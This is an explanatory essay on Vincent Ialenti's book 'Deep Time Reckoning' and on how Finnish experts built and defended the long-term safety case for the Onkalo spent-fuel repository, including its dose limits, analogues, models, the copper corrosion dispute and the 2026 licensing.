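# Vincent Ialenti's "Deep Time Reckoning" and how Finland's nuclear waste experts think about the far future

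## What is the book about, and what did the Finnish experts have to show?

In *Deep Time Reckoning: How Future Thinking Can Help Earth Now* (MIT Press, 2020), the anthropologist Vincent Ialenti writes about the experts in Finland who had to argue that used nuclear fuel, buried in rock under the island of Olkiluoto, would do no harm for tens or even hundreds of thousands of years. "Deep time" means geological spans of time, far longer than human history, and "deep time reckoning" is Ialenti's name for disciplined thinking about them. He wants readers who are neither Finns nor nuclear experts to learn from how these specialists worked.

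Ialenti holds a PhD in anthropology from Cornell University and later worked as an official at the US Department of Energy. He is now a research associate in environmental studies at California State Polytechnic University, Humboldt, according to the author's note to his *Scientific American* article *The mind-bending challenge of warning future humans about nuclear waste*. For the book, he did 32 months of fieldwork between 2012 and 2014 and drew on 121 informants, according to Antti Silvast's review in *Science & Technology Studies*. The informants came from the waste company, the regulator, research institutes, campaign groups and politics. Ialenti observed them in their offices and at seminars, and spent time with some of them outside work, including at a family summer cottage.

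The book is short, under 200 pages, and written more for educated general readers than for other anthropologists. It has exercises for the reader and a lexicon of technical terms at the back. The introduction presents the organisations involved. The four main chapters cover analogies between the far future and places scientists can study today, computer models, moving between near and distant time scales, and the unexpected death of a leading expert and how colleagues carried on the work. The conclusion makes recommendations based on the fieldwork. Ialenti's worry about what he calls the "deflation of expertise", a loss of public respect for expert knowledge, underlies the whole book.

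### The fuel and its barriers

Spent nuclear fuel stays highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years. Posiva, the company responsible for disposing of Finland's spent fuel, estimates that it will take about 100,000 years to become no more radioactive than the uranium ore it came from, according to an AFP report carried by eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). For now the fuel sits in interim storage at the power plants. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) points out that such storage works only while people look after it, because pools need active cooling and dry casks need guards, monitoring and eventual replacement.

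Finnish law leaves few other options. Waste from Finnish reactors has to stay in Finland, apart from minor exceptions such as small amounts sent abroad for research. Whoever disposes of it must plan so that safety does not depend on anyone monitoring the site afterwards. Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, STUK, sets out these duties in its *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018). The law also requires that exposure after disposal not exceed the level people consider acceptable at the time of the burial.

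Posiva's answer is Onkalo (Finnish for "cave"), a geological repository, meaning a set of tunnels deep in stable rock where workers seal the fuel in and leave it for good. The tunnels lie 400 to 450 metres down, as Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) describes them, in bedrock 1.9 billion years old. Between the fuel and the surface stands a series of barriers, each with its own job:

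- **The fuel itself.** It is a solid, and it holds much of the radioactive material in place.
- **The canister.** Twelve fuel assemblies go into a cast-iron insert inside a copper shell. The iron gives the canister mechanical strength, and the copper resists corrosion.
- **The bentonite buffer.** Each canister stands in a vertical hole in the tunnel floor, packed round with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and so closes gaps. The buffer also has to yield a little if the rock moves, which spares the canister.
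- **The backfill and plugs.** More swelling clay fills the tunnel, and a concrete plug closes it. Together they hold the other barriers in working order and stop the tunnels from becoming a route for escaping material.
- **The bedrock.** Little groundwater flows through it, and its chemistry should favour the canisters. It slows radionuclides (unstable atoms that give off radiation as they decay) on their way up. The depth protects the fuel from ice sheets above and from people.

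STUK requires these barriers to complement one another, so that disposal stays safe even if one or more of them deteriorates. It also takes as a starting point that the man-made barriers will effectively limit releases into the rock for at least about 10,000 years, a tenth of the time Posiva gives for the fuel to decline to the level of ore. A leak in the very distant future would therefore not by itself break the rules, which depend on how much escapes and how much of that reaches people.

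Posiva plans to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, at no more than 60 canisters a year. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), it expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s and then backfill and close the repository, after which responsibility for the fuel passes to the Finnish state.

### The safety case and the legal test

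No one can run a trial of a hundred thousand years, so Posiva has to make its argument on paper. This argument is called the safety case, which STUK defines as "documentation for demonstrating compliance with the long-term safety requirements". It consists of a large body of reports, models and supporting studies. Ialenti also uses "safety case" for the team that wrote it.

Guide YVL D.5 requires Posiva to describe the site, the waste and the barriers, and to set a measurable performance target for each thing a barrier is supposed to do. Posiva must then analyse three kinds of scenario: a base scenario in which every target is met, variants in which one or more barriers perform worse, and disturbances such as an earthquake-like movement of the rock. The calculations must be cautious enough that real releases and doses would very probably be lower than the computed ones. Posiva must also assess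 how confident anyone can be in the result and which assumptions most affect that confidence.

Posiva, which the power companies TVO and Fortum own, writes the safety case. STUK reviews it at the construction and operating stages and periodically after that, and it runs its own comparative analyses or commissions them from outside experts. Xinhua reports that STUK and its outside experts have put more than 250 person-years into supervising and assessing the project since 2000. The government grants the licences, but it needed a favourable opinion from STUK before it could grant the operating licence.

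The test itself has two parts, one for the first several thousand years and one for everything later.

For the earlier period, the most exposed people must receive a dose of less than 0.1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year from the repository. By comparison, STUK allows members of the public 0.01 mSv a year from the facility's normal operation, and 1 mSv from a type of accident expected less than once a century. The "most exposed people" are a hypothetical self-sustaining family or small village near the site, with a small lake and a shallow well. They drink the water, irrigate with it, give it to their animals and eat what grows there. The 0.1 mSv limit applies to the average dose in that community. Larger groups, living around a big lake or on the coast, have a stricter limit of 1 to 10 percent of that figure, depending on how many people are exposed.

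This dose limit applies for as long as experts can estimate human exposure "with sufficient reliability", and for at least several millennia. After that, STUK instead caps the yearly release of each radionuclide from the ground into the living environment. The caps are set in gigabecquerels (GBq), or billions of atomic decays per second.

| Radionuclides | Limit, GBq per year |
| --- | --- |
| Long-lived, alpha-emitting radium, thorium, protactinium, plutonium, americium and curium | 0.03 |
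| Selenium-79, niobium-94, iodine-129, neptunium-237 | 0.1 |
| Carbon-14, chlorine-36, caesium-135, long-lived uranium | 0.3 |
| Tin-126 | 1 |
| Technetium-99 | 3 |
| Zirconium-93 | 10 |
| Nickel-59 | 30 |
| Palladium-107 | 100 |

Staying under each cap separately is not enough. Posiva has to divide each release by its own limit and add up the fractions, and the total must come to less than one:

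R₁/L₁ + R₂/L₂ + R₃/L₃ + … < 1

If 0.06 GBq of iodine-129 and 0.15 GBq of carbon-14 escaped every year, each would be below its cap, at 60 and 50 percent, but the two percentages would add up to 110, over the limit of 100, and the repository would fail. Posiva may average the releases over periods of up to 100 years. The caps are set so that the repository's effects at most equal those of the natural radioactive materials in the earth's crust.

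The switch makes sense given what the experts can know. A dose depends on where people live and what they eat and drink, while a release depends mostly on metal, clay, rock and water. For the later period, STUK still asks for simplified models of how the land might look, with the same sort of family living on it, and lets Posiva assume that human habits and metabolism stay as they are today. Beyond a million years, Posiva can rely mainly on supporting evidence such as comparisons with nature.

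Posiva also has to consider unlikely events, such as rock movements that could break canisters, or people sinking a well at the site or drilling into a canister. For the human actions, it must assume that nobody remembers the waste is there and that the drilling could happen as early as 200 years after closure. It must assess how probable such events are and, where possible, what dose would follow. Any event that would cause significant exposure must have a very low probability.

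These figures come from the 2018 edition of the guide, whose table of release limits dates from 2013. The safety case that Ialenti saw predates both, and STUK judged it under a 2008 government decree.

### From construction licence to operating licence

Posiva submitted its safety case with its application for a construction licence in December 2012. Ialenti was in the field for most of 2012 through 2014, so he was there for the final work on the safety case and much of the review that followed.

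In a verdict published in November 2015, STUK (2015) found the analysis of safety after closure sufficient "for the purposes of the construction licence stage", and the methods generally up to the international level of the time. It also told Posiva to make the safety arguments clearer and to reduce the uncertainty about how the barriers would perform. In a separate statement on the construction licence, STUK (2015) expected exposure after closure to fall below the legal limits "with high probability". The government granted the licence that month. The repository was then due to open around 2023, according to SBS's *Finland approves underground nuclear waste storage plan*.

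Posiva began building the disposal facility in December 2016 and applied on 30 December 2021 for an operating licence starting in March 2024. STUK started its review in May 2022, and the ministry in charge wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023. The ministry then moved the deadline three times, to the end of 2024, the end of 2025 and the end of June 2026. Early in 2025, in *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (2025), STUK still hoped to finish well before the end of that year.

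World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* gives STUK's reasons for the last extension. Posiva's documents had deficiencies, and Posiva kept updating them as it modified the plant. STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose effect on long-term safety still needed analysis. One open question was how the clay would perform. Posiva had replaced the material in its original plans with a different one and had not finished the demonstration.

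STUK missed the June deadline too, by about a month. On 4 August 2026 it announced that the facility met the safety requirements, in an assessment that looked at least 100,000 and up to a million years ahead, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026. It is the first in the world for a repository of this kind and runs to the end of 2070, as Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reported. Posiva plans to bury fuel into the 2120s, so the licence covers less than half of the planned operating life.

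Posiva may not bury anything until it finishes its tests and STUK carries out a final inspection. Workers began drilling the first hole for real use on 26 August, according to World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026). That month, Posiva was aiming to be ready by the end of 2026, but it declined to give a start date when the licence came. On 30 November, Joule Post reported that no spent fuel had yet gone underground and estimated that burial would start in the first half of 2027, without naming a source for the estimate.

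The 2026 operating licence lends some indirect support to the forecasts in *Deep Time Reckoning*, because the site and the basic scheme of canister, clay and rock have stayed the same. But Ialenti watched experts make the case for a construction licence, and the operating licence rests on a later safety case. Posiva produced that safety case after STUK had asked for improvements, and it covers a design in which Posiva had changed the clay. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva must give STUK an updated version within ten years.

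## How did the experts reason about a future nobody can observe?

Posiva's *Safety case for the disposal of spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto*, submitted in 2012, rests mainly on calculations, but one volume, *Complementary Considerations*, contains other kinds of arguments. Many come from analogues, which are present or past objects and places that the experts studied as stand-ins for something in the far future.

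### Nails, a body and a glacier

*Can Remnants of Ancient Life Show Us How to Live Wisely Into the Future?* (Ialenti, 2015) explains that Posiva's experts used Roman iron nails to gauge how the canisters' cast-iron inserts might fare. The Romans threw the nails into a pit in Scotland about 2,000 years ago, when they abandoned their fortress at Inchtuthil. Nagra, Switzerland's nuclear waste organisation, found that the nails had corroded only a little. Posiva's experts assumed that the ground in Scotland was more corrosive than the repository will be, so iron that lasted 2,000 years there should last at least as long at Olkiluoto. Extending this to 100,000 years also requires assuming that the iron will keep corroding in the same way and no faster, and the nails aren't evidence for that. The nails also didn't have to bear a load, which is the insert's main job.

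In a Chinese tomb, archaeologists found a 2,100-year-old body that nobody had mummified. Its skin was still partly elastic, some of its joints could move, and the meat and vegetables buried with it had only partly decomposed. Posiva's experts credited a thick layer of clay around the coffin, which kept out air, and took this as a hint of how the bentonite buffer might protect a canister. But the buffer has a different task, which is to keep water and dissolved chemicals away from a hot metal container. The example also suffers from selection bias, because archaeologists don't find the bodies that clay failed to preserve.

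The experts compared the copper shell to a bronze cannon from the Swedish warship Kronan, which sank in the Baltic in 1676. Nautilus' *Looking Into the Far Future of Earth's First Long-Term Nuclear-Waste Vault* (2015) explains that they chose the cannon because it contains a lot of copper and lay for three centuries in harsh seawater, partly surrounded by clay. The comparison is limited because bronze is an alloy, the seabed is not granite, and three centuries is very short compared with the repository's intended lifespan.

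Solomon (2021), in *Solving a Wicked Problem in Deep Time*, a review of Ialenti's book, mentions that the experts drew on studies of how Greenland's glaciers advance and retreat, using them as a stand-in for Finland in a future ice age. The weight of an ice sheet would increase the pressure on the buried canisters. Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel*, give figures for Sweden's planned repository, which uses the same basic design. They put the pressure from groundwater and swollen clay at about 14 megapascals, and say the canister's insert must withstand around 50 in case a thick ice sheet covers the site. Large earthquakes near the repository are also most likely around ice ages. Scientists in Greenland can measure how ice affects rock and groundwater, but the rock and climate differ from Finland's, and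 a few decades of measurements cover very little of an ice age.

Both the experts and their critics warned Ialenti not to take the archaeological analogues too literally. *Natural and Anthropogenic Analogues for High-Level Nuclear Waste Disposal Repositories*, a review for the Canadian nuclear regulator (CNSC), says more bluntly that man-made analogues generally provide "non-technical (anecdotal) illustration". Natural analogues can offer more. *Complementary considerations in the safety case for the deep repository at Olkiluoto* reports that geologists have estimated how fast copper corrodes in groundwater over thousands of years by using veins of pure copper that formed in the bedrock at Hyrkkölä, Finland, more than a billion years ago.

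This is why the experts wanted several independent lines of evidence. The nails are too young, the cannon is the wrong metal, and a laboratory test uses the right metal but lasts only a few years. If all of them point to slow corrosion, one flaw is unlikely to explain the agreement. The argument is weaker when the lines of evidence share a flaw, so ten more well-preserved artefacts would add little, because all ten would have the same selection problem. Posiva used analogues to support the models and raise confidence in the results, but relied on calculations to test against the legal limits.

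### From groundwater to a dose

The calculations form a chain, in which one team's output is the next team's input. In *Deep Time Reckoning*, Ialenti describes how each model had to be complete before work on the next level could finish. In simplified form, the chain runs like this:

1. **Groundwater flow.** Modellers estimate how much water moves through the cracks in the rock, where it goes and how fast.
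2. **Radionuclide transport.** Other modellers suppose that a canister leaks. They use the water flows to work out how much of each radionuclide gets through the clay and rock, and how much decays on the way.
3. **The biosphere.** A third group feeds whatever reaches the surface into a model of the future landscape. The land at Olkiluoto is still rising after the last ice age, so this group also has to work out where the sea will retreat and where lakes and mires will form.
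4. **The dose.** Finally, the modellers assume what people living there eat and drink, and convert the radionuclides in their food and water into a yearly dose.

Ikonen, a consultant who previously worked on these assessments at Posiva, writes in *Requirement of the assessment strategy for biosphere in mature safety cases* that Posiva's landscape model for the third step alone contains hundreds of objects that change over time, each with several compartments and equations for what moves between them. Olkiluoto does not yet have the lakes and mires that the modellers expect, so researchers took measurements at a reference site that resembles the future one. Analogues therefore supply data for the chain as well as outside support for it.

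A made-up example shows how an error travels. Carbon-14 loses half its radioactivity about every 5,700 years. Suppose the groundwater modellers conclude that it needs 57,000 years to reach the surface. That is ten half-lives, so the fraction left on arrival is

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000

If the water actually moves twice as fast, the journey takes five half-lives, and the fraction left is

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 1/30

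So a twofold error in the first model has become an error of about 30 times in the second. The biosphere modellers can't see the mistake because they receive only a release figure. If they also underestimate the amount of carbon that gets into food by a factor of three, the final dose comes out about 100 times too low. The same mistake about the water would hardly matter for iodine-129, because its half-life is about 16 million years and nearly all of it would arrive either way.

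The experts dealt with uncertainty mainly by being deliberately pessimistic. The rules require cautious calculations, so each team leans towards the worse assumption. These overestimates multiply. If four teams in a chain each overestimate by a factor of three, the final calculated dose is 81 times too high, so it isn't anyone's best guess. Ikonen thinks heavy pessimism can also make it harder for people to see the actual risk.

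Pessimistic assumptions also protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. In the 1990s, Finnish assessments reduced the whole living environment to a drinking-water well with little dilution. Experts long considered this cautious. Then Swedish modellers showed that people might receive even higher doses from radionuclides building up over a long time in a peat bog, which the well model left out.

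Ikonen cites the historian of science Naomi Oreskes's argument that the more processes a model includes, the harder it is to know whether a test of it means anything. Critics of complex ecological models also complain that such models need too much data and multiply errors. Defenders reply that modellers can check more parts of a detailed model against field measurements, and that a mistake in any one part does less damage. Ikonen thinks both simple and complex models are useful and wants a balance between them.

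Assumptions also pass from one assessment to the next. According to SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, the modellers in a 2008 study of a variant design at Olkiluoto based their treatment of transport through the rock largely on an assessment called TILA-99, supported by newer site data. Where conditions at Olkiluoto differed from those in Sweden, they chose values largely by "expert judgement". Reusing old values is reasonable if they were good, but assessments that share values are not independent checks, and reviewers can notice this only if somebody has written down where the numbers came from. For the biosphere work, Posiva introduced a procedure in which the team systematically lists its main assumptions, the remaining uncertainties and the weak points in its data.

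### The hunter of 5710 CE

The chain ends with a person, and at this point the experts stopped forecasting. Ialenti's article *The Art of Pondering Distant Future Earths*, adapted from the book, illustrates this with a scene set near Olkiluoto in 5710 CE. A man who works at a medical centre has spent his day off in the forest, hunting moose and deer and picking berries and mushrooms. He drinks water from a village well. His husband brings him fried potatoes, cereal, peas and beef, all from local farms, where the cattle drink from a nearby river and the crops get their water from three lakes.

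Ialenti explains why the modellers' picture of life 3,700 years from now is so oddly familiar. Posiva judged that nobody can predict technology or cultural habits even decades ahead, so it told its modellers to assume that lifestyles, population patterns and nutritional needs in western Finland would not change much over the next 10,000 years. The modellers also assumed that people would eat only local food.

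The experts use the hunter to test whether somebody who lived like this, in this place, would get too high a dose. The hunter is much like a crash-test dummy, which engineers don't build to predict who will be driving. As a forecast, the hunter would be absurd, because ways of life change so much over such long periods. Ten thousand years ago nobody in Finland farmed, and even today few Finns live only on what grows around them.

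Assuming that people eat only local food raises the calculated dose and makes the test stricter, since anyone who buys food from elsewhere swallows less of what leaks from the repository. Assuming that lifestyles stay constant, however, could make the calculated dose too high or too low. People in 5710 might live in sealed cities and never touch the soil, or they might live mainly on a plant that concentrates a radionuclide. The argument for holding lifestyles constant is partly ethical. Ikonen quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's principle that later generations should be safe without having to take "significant protective actions". If Posiva counted on future filters or cancer cures, it would be leaving part of that protection to later generations.

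The landscape in the scene, by contrast, is a forecast based on the gradual rise of the land, which scientists can measure today. The modellers expected the three lakes to form as the land rises, and named them Liiklanjärvi, Tankarienjärvi and Mäntykarinjärvi. One of the experts told Ialenti in a Helsinki café that by 52,000 CE people would be able to walk from Turku to Stockholm. Ialenti invented other details. In a scene set in 12,020 CE, the repository's records have burned in a global war in 3112, and farmers tell stories of a venomous flying snake that guards an underground cave. He presents the forecasts and the inventions in the same confident tone, so readers have to work out which is which.

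The modellers can show that if the barriers and the rock behave as a given scenario describes, and if people live roughly as they do now, doses stay within the limit. Staying within the limit in many scenarios is good evidence of safety, but it doesn't show which scenario will happen or whether Finland will still exist in 5710.

### Deadlines, overview and the death of Seppo

Ialenti went to Finland expecting to study the distant future, but most of the experts were more concerned with whether they would finish a report by the end of the summer, who was about to retire and whether the funding would last another year. *When Deep Time Becomes Shallow* (Ialenti, 2014) describes them running models and "splitting hairs over datasets" in ordinary offices with coffee machines and saunas.

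When work is divided this finely, someone has to keep track of the whole argument, because a specialist can spend years on one clay mineral without knowing whether it matters to the dose. In the book, Ialenti describes experts who moved back and forth between their own detail and the larger argument, which he regards as a skill. Posiva's *Safety Case Plan* (2008) also provides for an overview. It lists separate reports on the disposal system, the processes acting on it, the scenarios, the models and data, and the results, with a summary report to combine them. These reports help only if they contain what the experts know, and for a long time a good part of that knowledge was in one man's head.

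Seppo, Ialenti's pseudonym for one of the experts, had been a leader of the safety case work since the 1980s and had developed many of the methods for modelling the region's ecosystem. Ialenti (2017), in *Death and succession among Finland's nuclear waste experts*, reports that colleagues remembered Seppo as brilliant and usually right, but also as a "dictator" who slammed doors. He fired his right-hand man, Gustav, twice, and fired another modeller, Rasmus, whose work he allegedly compared to playing computer games. Both men soon got their jobs back. Seppo never became a manager. His power came from knowing things nobody else knew, and he was reluctant to write down the assumptions behind his methods.

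In the mid-2000s Seppo died in a bicycle accident. One insider said the project came to a temporary but "screeching halt". Colleagues searched the folders on his computer and tried to understand notes he had scribbled in the margins of old drafts. They had to divide up his duties, and Posiva had to hire new people. It took months to get the work properly organised again.

Posiva then gave Seppo's role to SafCa, a group of fewer than ten specialists overseen by Posiva managers and foreign consultants. It also relied more on databases, outside reviews, audits and documentation requirements, so that others could trace how the experts had reached a result. Across the nuclear sector, Ialenti saw organisations pair experts close to retirement with new recruits and try to record what older scientists knew. He points out that the Olkiluoto project needs a stable organisation for at least 140 years,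 in a country with few specialists.

Not everyone thought the new way was better. Gustav missed the 1980s, when the team had felt like a family, and complained about experts who promoted themselves and who worried about how the safety case looked. He joked that Seppo was sitting on a cloud and begging God to send him to hell, so that he wouldn't have to watch the safety case "descend further into bullshit". Seppo also continued to influence the science after his death. In *Spectres of Seppo*, Ialenti (2020) recounts how Gustav, still preoccupied with his old boss, pressed colleagues to reconsider how they modelled Finland's future ecosystems.

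This account comes from colleagues' memories, which Ialenti mostly collected years after the accident, and he says he was not trying to establish exactly what Seppo did or thought. It is convincing evidence that a project meant to outlast civilisations depended on one person, but weaker evidence that the reforms improved the safety case, since nobody compared its quality before and after. In 2015 STUK was still asking Posiva for clearer arguments.

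### Will the copper last?

The main outside doubt about the physical forecasts is whether the canister will last. In 1978 the Swedish Corrosion Institute concluded that copper canisters would stay intact for more than 100,000 years, and SKB and Posiva upheld this in a 2001 review, according to *KBS-TR-90 Twenty-five Years On*. The reasoning is that copper needs oxygen to corrode quickly and deep groundwater contains almost none.

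Researchers at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology dispute this. They argue that copper can take oxygen from the water molecules themselves, in which case corrosion would never stop. Litmanen, Kari and colleagues (2014), in *Socio-technical risk governance through dyadic risk dialogue*, trace the controversy, which had been running in Sweden since 2007 and reached Finland later. One of the critics, Szakálos (2020), points to copper that spent seven years in an underground laboratory at Äspö in Sweden. Corrosion had worked its way 1.36 millimetres into the boundaries between the metal's grains. The copper shell is 50 millimetres thick, so at the same rate it would last

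50 ÷ 1.36 × 7 ≈ 260 years

STUK expects the man-made barriers to work for about 10,000 years, so if Szakálos is right, the design fails.

According to Litmanen and colleagues, Posiva held that corrosion does not happen without oxygen and that copper corrodes extremely slowly at that depth. Over the years STUK pressed for more research on copper, which Posiva had to supply. Litmanen and colleagues found that this long exchange had made STUK something of a consultant to the project it was judging, although it acted more like a regulator on big decisions. The public had little or no part in the exchange. In June 2026 Jarkko Kyllönen, a safety expert at STUK, still named copper corrosion and ice-age earthquakes as the main long-term risks, but called the results of the risk assessments "positive", according to AFP's *In Finland, radioactive spent nuclear fuel soon to be buried underground* (2026).

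The Swedish regulator has given a more detailed answer for Sweden's version of the design. Strömberg and colleagues, who work there, accept that copper can react with pure water, but the reaction gives off hydrogen and stops once a little has built up. With the known corrosion product, it stops when the hydrogen pressure reaches a billionth of a bar. The critics' figure is a million times higher, but it depends on a copper compound that nobody has isolated. Szakálos counters that Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US has confirmed the higher figure.

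A separate experiment at Äspö is relevant to the 260-year estimate. Copper left there for 20 years had corroded about as much as copper removed after only a few years. That fits an early burst of corrosion from trapped oxygen, followed by very little, and counts against extrapolating in a straight line from seven years to several centuries. However, Szakálos cites a different experiment, and this one doesn't explain the damage between the grains. Part of the 20-year test also showed signs of corrosion by sulphide, which is a different process.

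Sulphide is the threat the companies themselves take most seriously, and how much of it reaches the copper depends on the clay. Strömberg and colleagues describe a pessimistic calculation in which the clay has largely washed away around every canister and the groundwater contains a lot of sulphide. Even then, only a handful of Sweden's 6,000 canisters fail within a million years. In a more extreme case, all 6,000 have already failed when the repository closes. The highest dose is then around 1 millisievert a year, close to natural background radiation. So the clay and rock could prevent a catastrophe without the copper, but the dose would be ten times the Finnish limit.

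These figures are for a Swedish site, and the answer for Olkiluoto depends on its own water and clay. The Posiva chemist Lauri Parviainen told AFP, "So if the bentonite stays in place, we are safe." That is why Posiva's unfinished work on the new clay mattered to STUK's review. The Finnish Association for Nature Conservation rightly objects that nobody can guarantee Onkalo's safety for thousands of years, but Finnish law does not require a guarantee. In August 2026, STUK found that Posiva had met the law's requirements.

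## Can deep-time thinking become a skill for every citizen?

Posiva's experts wrote their assessment of future lakes, mires and food chains to get a construction licence. In an essay for New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), Ialenti recalls looking down at Finland from an aeroplane in December 2013 and realising that the assessment had changed how he saw the landscape's distant past and future. In *Deep Time Reckoning*, he tries to pass that experience on to people who will never read a safety case.

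### Two crises and two aims

Ialenti's argument starts from two overlapping crises. In the environmental one, people are changing the climate, the mix of species and the rock record in ways that will last for hundreds of thousands of years, yet most of us struggle to picture the next few decades. The other is the deflation of expertise, in which experts lose institutional support and public respect. In a 2021 radio interview, Ialenti said he noticed it on returning from Finland to the United States, where people angry at elites were also dismissing science. Silvast points to a version of it in research, where organisations increasingly judge people by productivity goals rather than by what they know.

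Ialenti thinks that people who learn from long-sighted experts and practise thinking far ahead should take better care of the planet and better understand what experts are for. He calls this habit "long-termism". He wants citizens to practise it and society to support the experts it already has.

The first aim needs evidence that people who do the exercises go on to act differently, and the second needs evidence that expert knowledge is being wasted and that reforms would save it. The aims could also conflict. Someone who has spent a month imagining the next ice age might come to respect glaciologists more, or might decide that they can manage without glaciologists. Solomon links the deflation of expertise in the US to social media, where everyone can be an expert on anything.

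In a mostly admiring review, *The Time and space for Earthly reckoning is here and now*, Gren (2021) wonders whether the climate emergency has brought the future so close that the time to act is now. Ialenti would agree about acting now, since the aim stated in the book's subtitle is to "help Earth now". The long view clearly adds something for nuclear waste or plastic, because the harm could come late, but it adds less for carbon emissions. The next few decades already give people enough reason to act, and it's hard to see why harm in the year 12,020 would persuade somebody who isn't persuaded by harm in 2060.

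### From mountain walks to company departments

The simplest exercises need only a place and some reading. When hiking in the Appalachians, Ialenti used to think of the Alps or the Himalayas to imagine how much taller the mountains around him once were. This exercise relies on analogues, as the experts' work does. In the book he also suggests picturing a familiar city as archaeologists might dig it up thousands of years from now, or a nearby coast under water. Readers are supposed to look up the science as they go and ask where their analogies fail.

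Other exercises consist of questions. In Long Now's *Deep Time Underground* (2024), Ialenti imagines an American farmer asking how a banker, an ecologist or a crow would see the farm's future, how homesteading and the Dust Bowl shaped the land, and what the region will look like in 22,000 and 220,000 CE.

His institutional proposals are more ambitious:

- Schools would teach long-range thinking from an early age, and every pupil would write an essay before graduating on how to be a good ancestor.
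- Companies would set up divisions for days, decades, centuries and even many millennia, each planning for its own time span.
- An international association would bring long-range experts together, for instance climate scientists with nuclear waste specialists and palaeontologists with archivists. It would run conferences and clubs.
- Organisations would make experts write down what they know and train successors. They would interview the colleagues of experts who had died and put the results in an international archive. Leading specialists would never all travel in the same plane.

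Some of his ideas are more playful, such as television game shows about deep time and writing the year 2022 as 002022. Solomon describes the education programme and the reorganised society as thought experiments, which seems fair.

The rules for preserving knowledge have the best support from the fieldwork. Seppo's death had stalled the safety case, and the book describes a similar loss at VTT, Finland's state research centre. A computer scientist there was the only person who knew how to use a certain code, and when he died suddenly, about 20 years of experience was lost. Relying on one person's knowledge like this is a bad way to run a project, whatever one believes about deep time.

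The case for a Centuries Division is weaker. Posiva does long-term safety work because it can't bury any fuel until it has convinced STUK. A chemicals company's board could ignore its Centuries Division's scenarios, however good they were. Katie Mummah, a nuclear engineering student, is also sceptical about companies in her Edge Effects review, *Reckoning With Deep Time For A Livable World*. Ialenti asks what would happen if people grew up seeing long-term thinking as a civic duty, like not littering. Mummah replies that companies promoted the duty not to litter because it shifted the blame for waste onto consumers.

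Ialenti partly anticipates this. In Long Now he writes that "individual actions will not be enough", and asks whether the law should impose long-term duties on environmentally extractive industries that won't accept them voluntarily. He leaves this as a question, but it is probably the most promising of these ideas, because a legal duty made Posiva do the work.

### A farmer in 12,020 CE

The scene of the farmer who lives above Onkalo shows what an exercise can do. Ialenti tells it as a story, but a reader could work through it in steps:

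1. **Change the land.** Olkiluoto has risen and is no longer an island. The old coastal bay is now small lakes, peat bogs and mires. A reader elsewhere would start with what geologists expect of their own area.
2. **Take away the knowledge.** The repository was a state secret that leaked several times and then faded from memory. War destroyed most of the records, and even the government knows little about the site.
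3. **Follow one person's day.** The farmer catches pike in a nearby lake, and the farms around her grow peas, sugar beet and wheat. If the repository leaked, the fish and the crops could both carry radionuclides to her.
4. **Ask what still protects her.** The only warning left is the legend of the flying snake, Lohikäärme, which kills anyone who digs too near its cave. She knows the story and thinks that people who believe it are fools.
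5. **Come back to the present.** What is under the reader's own town that would be dangerous if everybody forgot about it?

In the clever fourth step, the warning has survived but the reason for it hasn't, so the most level-headed people in the district ignore it. The copper, clay and rock therefore have to protect the farmer without relying on anyone's memory. Finnish law already requires safety that doesn't depend on monitoring, so here the exercise leads to a sound rule.

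The models, not this exercise, estimate how likely a leak is and what dose the farmer would get. Someone who thinks of an old landfill in the last step has a good question for the town council, but will need a hydrologist to answer it.

### Should anyone leave a warning?

In his later *Scientific American* essay, Ialenti applies the same device to Canada. Feloo, a hunter in 51,500 CE, eats caribou above a repository that Canada plans to build near Ignace, Ontario. Drone wars destroyed the records in 2323, and people tell stories of a horned water panther that punishes those who dig too deep. Ialenti then turns to a real policy question, whether the builders of a repository should try to warn people like Feloo at all.

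In the 1980s and 1990s, US task forces discussed how to mark the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which holds waste from the nuclear weapons programme. They proposed fields of concrete thorns, slabs with warnings in many languages and signs with the face from Munch's *The Scream*. Other people suggested an "atomic priesthood" to pass on the warning through ritual, or cats engineered to glow near radiation, with folklore to teach people to run when the cats glowed.

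Finland chose to leave no monument because the rock holds nothing worth mining and a monument might attract the curious. In France, a 2016 law requires the planned Cigéo repository to stay reversible for at least a century after operations begin, so that later citizens can take the waste out. Canada has yet to decide, and its waste organisation has assumed only that records, markers and social memory will prevent accidental digging for at least 300 years.

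Ialenti is cautious about monuments. In New Humanist's *How do we warn future generations about our toxic waste*, he points out that a poet in 1599 called Stonehenge a "huge, dumb heap", while Newton a century later connected it with Solomon's Temple. He thinks Canada could learn from long-lasting institutions and stories, such as a Japanese building firm that stayed independent for over 1,400 years and Aboriginal Australian accounts of volcanic eruptions that match geological evidence dating back nearly 37,000 years. But the firm, like the well-preserved body in the Chinese tomb, is an example chosen because it survived, which leaves out the firms that failed. A story can also preserve the memory of an eruption for a thousand generations without preserving any advice on what to do about it.

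Planners in all these countries thought hard about much the same future, but they disagreed about whether to frighten people off, let them forget or leave them the choice. They also differed over what the living owe to later people and how far to trust them. Better long-range thinking among citizens might improve that argument, but it wouldn't settle it. In practice, the experts often worry about a nearer future. In *The Time & Temporalities of Nuclear Waste* (2025), a roundtable in which Ialenti also took part, Jean-Noël Dumont, who used to run the memory programme at France's waste agency, says he focuses mainly on the first few centuries after closure because that is what the regulations require.

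### Do the exercises change decisions?

The exercises copy the experts' ways of thinking without the data and criticism that made them reliable. A modeller at Posiva who gets the groundwater wrong has a fair chance of finding out, because a colleague may object, a borehole may give a different reading, or STUK may send the report back. A citizen who imagines the local coast under water and is wrong about the sea level by 50 metres will probably never know.

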